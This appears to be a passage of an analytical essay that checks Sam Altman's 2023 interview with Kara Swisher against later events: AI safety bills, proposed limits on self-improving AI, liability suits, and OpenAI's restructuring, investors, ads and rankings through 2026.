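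A senator did block a bill for mandatory reviews on the same day, as reported. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, as Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, confirmed from Warner's office. The Senate never voted, so the episode doesn't show how much support the bill had. Cruz complained that the bill gave too much authority to a new safety board and the Commerce Department, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He preferred a role for independent judges and wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

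| Measure | Force | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Mandatory until Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Reports on very large training runs, security and red-team results |
| CAISI agreements, from August 2024 | Voluntary | Models before public release |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Auditors' checks on whether systems behave as intended |
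| Warner's bill, September 2026 | Mandatory, but Cruz blocked it | New models at least 45 days before release, safety plans, and incidents within 30 days (72 hours for imminent threats to national security) |

Cruz said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risks with senators from both parties, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published that same morning, reported that the talks had stalled. Two weeks earlier, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had reported that the industry's increasingly urgent warnings were meeting political resistance in Washington. Altman's recommendation had therefore gone largely unheeded after three and a half years, partly because he himself had argued against the stronger version in 2025.

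### Limits on self-improving AI

At the end of November 2026 Altman changed his position again. He and Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI can get, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits would rise as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grew. Hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a "speed limit". *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei gave figures for his own company: a delay of at least six weeks before training the next model, and a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

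Altman explained his reasoning on a podcast from the investment firm a16z, released on 6 December. He was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help. He said his confidence that people could "push the button" on this without anything going wrong was "not super-high". He called himself a natural accelerationist and said he had reached his conclusion reluctantly.

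Accounts differ on who would set the limits. Sanders says governments would impose them, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, says AI companies would agree on them. Altman's quoted words, "we are going to need limits", don't specify which. They are a recommendation if governments are to act, but partly a commitment if the companies are, and OpenAI could begin to keep that commitment without waiting for Congress. He was clearer about cryptography. In 凤凰网's translation, he says governments should set the order of research and decide who learns what and when, which would give them a much larger role than letting auditors watch.

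Altman had suggested a similar limit before. In May 2023 he, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever wrote on OpenAI's website that the leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability. Public use was his main method of making AI safe in 2023, but on the podcast he said limits seemed more important to him than a rule that everybody gets to use models before companies use them for automated research.

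### A global regulator

Altman also told Swisher that companies whose systems might become AGI needed a new global regulator, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He said existing bodies should regulate the uses of AI, with the Food and Drug Administration, for instance, handling medical advice. He prefaced these views by saying that the subject was far outside his expertise.

After Altman left, Swisher and her co-host, Raza, disagreed about the idea of a global body. Raza said it was "never gonna happen" and asked when the last good one had existed. Swisher thought it could work. She pointed to international ethical norms on cloning and to nuclear non-proliferation. Non-proliferation was imperfect, she said, but "we still haven't set one off". Raza attributed that to deterrence.

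They were partly talking about different things. Deterrence may explain why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but it doesn't explain why only nine countries have them when many more could have built them. Treaties and inspections are part of the reason. The IAEA's inspectors check countries' declarations of nuclear material, and its board can report violations to the UN Security Council. Even so, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

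AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear programs. Uranium is scarce and enriching it takes large, specialized plants, whereas anyone can copy a finished model onto a hard drive. The nearest equivalent to an enrichment plant is the cluster of chips used to train models, so an AI inspectorate would probably have to start there. It would also have to look inside private companies, mostly in the United States and China, and neither government has offered to allow that.

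No international body had such powers by late 2026. The United Nations has a scientific panel that assesses evidence on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, and national AI safety institutes compare testing methods through an international network. None of these can enter a data center, license a training run or punish a company. The European Union comes closest, since its AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers, but the law covers only the European market. Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, and US and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. Raza's forecast of "never" is right so far. Altman recommended a global regulator but did not predict that there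 would be one.

Her other objection was that regulation can protect established companies, which can afford to comply when a new competitor may not be able to. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.5% of it on compliance, while a company with $100 million spends 50%. Altman's capability threshold partly addresses this by exempting small companies, but only until one of them builds a system good enough to compete. Voluntary rules can have the same effect. Nolan found that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secret federal framework, which the government had worked out with the largest ones.

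### Liability

Swisher's example was a Snapchat chatbot, built on GPT, that had reportedly told a 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, but she doubted that it covered text produced by a company's own model. Altman said AI companies shouldn't have full immunity, though he understood why people would want to limit liability so that companies could experiment. He thought a new law would need several frameworks, and that where someone had altered a model, liability should fall on "the last person that touches it".

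That rule works well for a company that downloads a model and removes its safeguards. It also makes OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT, which no one else modifies. The rule is harder to apply to Snapchat's chatbot, because Snap wrote the bot's instructions but OpenAI trained and ran the underlying model. If writing instructions counts as touching the model, OpenAI could avoid responsibility for nearly everything its business customers build.

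People have sued OpenAI under existing law. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued for wrongful death in California, claiming product liability and negligence. Seven more families and users sued in November. OpenAI denied causing Raine's death and said he had broken its terms of use. NBC News reported that the company also claimed immunity under Section 230, although Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that Section 230 was not even the right framework. Lawyers usually plead every defense they can, so the filing is weak evidence of what law OpenAI wants. In May 2025 a Georgia court dismissed a defamation claim from a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because the company warns users that the model makes mistakes.

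OpenAI has mostly argued for limits on AI regulation and liability. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to shield companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership from state laws on the security of frontier models. In April 2026, according to Wired, it supported an Illinois bill to protect developers from liability for disasters, such as those killing at least 100 people, if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill would rule out claims against these developers for ordinary carelessness in the most harmful cases, though it would not give them full immunity.

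Other lawmakers were moving in the opposite direction. A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was planning a separate liability bill. Congress had passed neither when it left for the midterm elections.

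### Open-weight models

When Swisher asked about Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers had made for about $600, Altman said that "very good" open-weight models would arrive in the coming years and that this was "totally unstoppable". The researchers had made Alpaca by training Llama, a Meta model whose parameters had leaked online, on answers generated by one of OpenAI's models.

The first part of the forecast was right. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released an open-weight reasoning model in January 2025 that came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and OpenAI released its own open-weight models that August. By 2026, models such as China's Kimi K3 were good enough to alarm officials in Washington, although Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* suggested the alarm might be unwarranted. The forecast was fairly safe, since Llama was already circulating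 and Alpaca had shown how cheaply people could improve it.

No one has really tested whether the spread of these models could have been stopped. The Commerce Department considered restricting them under Biden's executive order but recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor the risks instead. The US government has restricted exports of the chips used to train models, which can slow foreign developers but can't recall models that people have already downloaded.

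## OpenAI's nonprofit control, investors and revenue

### The capped-profit structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, but by March 2023 it was selling subscriptions and had taken billions of dollars from Microsoft. Altman told Swisher that the nonprofit still governed the business. Employees and investors held shares in a "capped-profit" company and could earn only a limited return, and the nonprofit "gets everything over a certain amount". If OpenAI did only moderately well, he said, the nonprofit would get very little. The cap was meant to apply if OpenAI built AGI well ahead of everyone else and became worth more than perhaps any existing company.

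Swisher asked what the cap was. In New York magazine's text, Altman answers that it changes as OpenAI raises more money and that he doesn't know the number off the top of his head. OpenAI had published one figure, for its first investors. When it set up the structure in 2019, it limited their returns to 100 times their investment and said it expected lower multiples for later investors. A first investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion, far more than most venture investments return. The Economist reported later in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in under four years.

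An illustration with invented figures shows what the nonprofit stood to receive. Suppose OpenAI is worth *V* and the capped claims of investors and employees come to *C*. Once those claims are paid in full, the nonprofit's part is

$$N_{\text{cap}} = V - C$$

If *V* is $1 trillion and *C* is $200 billion, the nonprofit gets $800 billion. With ordinary shares it would get a fixed fraction *s* of the whole:

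$$N_{\text{shares}} = sV$$

The nonprofit now owns about 22.5% of the company, so its share of the same $1 trillion would be $225 billion. The capped structure would give the nonprofit more than its current stake does if the company were worth far more than the capped claims, and less otherwise.

Altman said OpenAI let investors in because of the cost of scaling. It had tried to raise that much money as a nonprofit, he said, but no one would give it. The early donations support his account, since backers pledged $1 billion in 2015 but the nonprofit had received only $133 million by 2021, according to tax filings.

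Altman had also approached the US government. He thought the government would have started the project itself in "a really well-functioning society", as it had started others in the past. Since it hadn't, he saw no sense in waiting while other countries built AGI first. That argument explains why OpenAI wanted so much capital, but it depends on the assumption that OpenAI had to compete to build AGI.

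### Musk's criticism and Microsoft's influence

Swisher read out a complaint by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and was one of its main early donors, that it was now a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". Altman said most of this was untrue and that Musk knew it. Microsoft was a big investor, but Altman said it had no board seat and that OpenAI was fully independent of it.

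Musk had a personal stake in criticizing OpenAI. In 2018 he had proposed taking control of it himself or folding it into Tesla, and he left the board after the other founders refused. He had also incorporated a competitor, xAI, less than two weeks before the interview. Altman was right about the board seat, but Musk's complaint about Microsoft still had some merit. Microsoft could have a great deal of influence over OpenAI without a board vote, because it supplied the computers OpenAI used to train and run its models and had promised it another $10 billion that January.

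The nonprofit's power was first seriously tested eight months after the interview, when the board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had almost no warning, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was back as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

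Altman had described the formal arrangement to Swisher accurately, since the nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive without asking its largest investor. But the board could not maintain that decision once Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. Microsoft then received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining the partnership.

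OpenAI and Microsoft's relationship has since become less exclusive, but they remain just as closely tied. In the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In April 2026, the companies dropped a clause that had made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's only cloud provider. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) cites Microsoft's annual filing, which records $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI for the year to June 2026. That is nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft has committed to invest in OpenAI altogether, but the filing doesn't give the profit on that revenue.

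### From capped returns to ordinary shares

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove the cap and end the nonprofit's control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would hold shares in it and run charitable projects. Investors were pressing for the change. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, reserved the right to cut its investment from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025.

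Former employees and other critics objected in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, addressed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit. On 5 May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It still planned to remove the cap. Altman told staff that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong companies competing. This was at least consistent with what he had told Swisher when he justified the cap by imagining OpenAI with a large lead.

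OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. Everyone's capped claims became ordinary shares, which later fundraising diluted.

| Holder | October 2025 | Estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.5% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23.3% |
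| Employees and other investors | 47% | 54.2% |

OpenAI does not publish a full list of its shareholders, but the estimates are plausible. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) gives the size of the spring fundraising, and new shares worth $122 billion in a company worth $852 billion would reduce a 26% holding to

$$26\% \times \left(1 - \frac{122}{852}\right) \approx 22.3\%$$

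Microsoft still put its stake in OpenAI at about 27% on 31 March 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI was just completing the funding round then, so Microsoft had presumably not counted the new shares.

Musk tried to have the courts undo the restructuring. He had sued OpenAI and Altman in February 2024, accusing them of betraying the company's founding agreement, and his case reached a jury in the spring of 2026. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, puts his claim at $150 billion. On 18 May the jury found that he had missed the three-year legal deadline for suing. OpenAI won and the restructuring stands, but because the verdict was about the deadline, it doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its promises to its early donors.

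### What the nonprofit gained and lost

OpenAI argues that the nonprofit ended up far richer. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes The New York Times, which obtained the nonprofit's tax filing for 2025. The nonprofit began the year with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, more than any other American charity. After the spring funding round, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* put the stake at over $180 billion and said the Foundation could now fund more work on health and on protecting society from AI's risks.

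The comparison with $14 million is misleading because it leaves out the nonprofit's existing right to all profits above the cap, which could have been worth a fortune but didn't count as money on hand. Critics complain that the nonprofit exchanged this right for a fixed percentage, and so gave up most of the profits in the case Altman had described to Swisher, where OpenAI succeeds beyond any existing company.

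How much it gave up depends on the size of the capped claims, which OpenAI has not published. At the $1.25 trillion valuation of November 2026, the two formulas give the nonprofit the same amount when

$$C = (1 - 0.225) \times \$1.25\text{ trillion} \approx \$970\text{ billion}$$

Investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI. If all of it had come in on capped terms, an average cap of a little over five times their money would have used up the $970 billion, even before counting employees. So the nonprofit may not have lost anything at today's valuation. At a valuation of $5 trillion, however, the same claims would have left it about $4 trillion, while its shares would be worth $1.1 trillion. The chance of such an outcome also gave the old right some value in advance.

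OpenAI did leave the Foundation a smaller version of that right. The Foundation will receive additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The $26.8 billion in the tax filing presumably refers to this right. The Foundation has also kept legal control of the business. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) treats that control as settled, but it is hard to distinguish from the company's own judgment, since all but one of the Foundation's directors were also directors of the business in April 2026.

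The OpenAI Foundation has so far spent very little. In 2025 it gave $41 million to more than 200 organizations, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 of the $167 billion it held at the end of the year. It had owned its shares in the company for only two months by then, and it has since hired staff and announced plans for disease research, so comparing its giving with its assets will be fairer in a year or two. A private foundation would have to pay out around 5% of its assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation. Most of its wealth is in shares that it can't easily sell while the company is private.

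### The delayed share sale

OpenAI confirmed in June 2026 that it had filed for an IPO. In September Altman ruled out an IPO that year. He told Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" given "everything happening with safety", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, links the remark to the public alarm that followed a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, connect the delay to growing fears of AI doomsday.

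Private investors have given OpenAI enough money to delay going public. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) appeared on 7 November. Five days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a higher total from CNBC, probably for the same round. But $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon promised in the spring is conditional on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone.

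### Subscriptions and advertising

When Altman spoke to Swisher, OpenAI's two main sources of income were consumers, who could pay $20 a month for the premium version of ChatGPT, and businesses, which paid by the amount of text their software sent to and received from the models. Swisher called advertising the "original sin of the internet" and said she had been struck by someone's remark that the internet would have turned out less evil if people had paid for it by subscription. Altman said he was excited to see whether OpenAI could build a "mass-scale, subscription-funded, not-ad-funded business", but he didn't rule out ads.

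The subscription half of that worked. By April 2025 ChatGPT had 20 million paying subscribers. At $20 a month each, they would bring in $4.8 billion a year, more than OpenAI's entire 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion. But most people use ChatGPT without paying, and every answer uses computing power that OpenAI has to pay for.

In May 2024 Altman was still calling advertising a "last resort". On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in the United States for users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. It said that the ads would be labeled and would not influence ChatGPT's answers. By the end of March, it said, they were bringing in money at a rate of more than $100 million a year. OpenAI's total revenue was then about $2 billion a month, so ads supplied roughly 0.4% of it.

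That early figure comes from a trial in one country, so it is weak evidence of what the ads will eventually earn. OpenAI has more reason to expand them now than it did in February. According to EconoTimes, its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and the quarter's performance was almost 20% below the company's projections. Altman hedged in 2023, so he didn't break a promise, but ChatGPT now has ads and he had said he hoped to build a business without them.

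### Whether OpenAI still has the best product

Altman told Swisher that there was room for many companies and forecast, almost in passing, that "we'll just continue to offer the best product". In November 2026, however, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in its Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests.

ChatGPT has remained extremely popular, and in September it was the fifth-most-visited website in the world. But people may prefer it for its features or price, or because they started with it, so its popularity doesn't prove that it is the best. A product is more than its model, but if "best" means the most capable, the forecast was wrong.

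Altman was also wrong about where OpenAI's main competition would come from. When Swisher asked about Anthropic and Google, he said he didn't worry about companies that trained large language models in much the same way as OpenAI. He worried about "three smart people in a garage" with a completely different theory of how to build AGI, and said he was watching one such effort but wouldn't name it. Anthropic, which had followed the same general approach as OpenAI, later overtook it. That competition also put pressure on OpenAI to shorten its safety testing.

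### Swisher's warning

After Altman described his greatest hope for AI, Swisher told him he sounded "alarmingly like the people I met 25 years ago". She said some of those founders had not changed, but in many cases greed, money and power had "seeped in".

Money usually changes founders through their shares, and Altman appears to have none in OpenAI. The VC Corner (2026) describes a list of OpenAI's shareholders that circulated that spring and gave his holding as "None/Pending". The list was an unofficial reconstruction, but Altman had also told the Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company. He does have large investments elsewhere, including in the fusion company Helion, and running OpenAI gives him power even without shares. Swisher's warning applies more to OpenAI than to Altman himself. The company gave up the cap and began selling ads as its need for money grew, and both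 decisions can be explained without personal greed.

In Vox Media's recording, Swisher opens by calling OpenAI a nonprofit that is "now very much for profit", and a few minutes later says of Altman, "I really like him". Altman interviewed her in 2024 while she was promoting her memoir, *Burn Book*, and several reviewers thought she had been too close for too long to the founders she was now criticizing. But she reported both sides of Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Within hours she posted that the company was split over profit and speed, and that one of her sources called the dismissal a coup while another thought it was right.

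The interview gives some support to both views of Swisher. She put Musk's harshest criticism to Altman directly, and when he denied watching any rival closely, she told him, "I kind of don't believe you". But when he couldn't say what the profit cap was, she asked only a few short questions before returning to Musk. Four years earlier, OpenAI had published a cap of 100 times their investment for its first investors, but neither Swisher nor Altman mentioned it.
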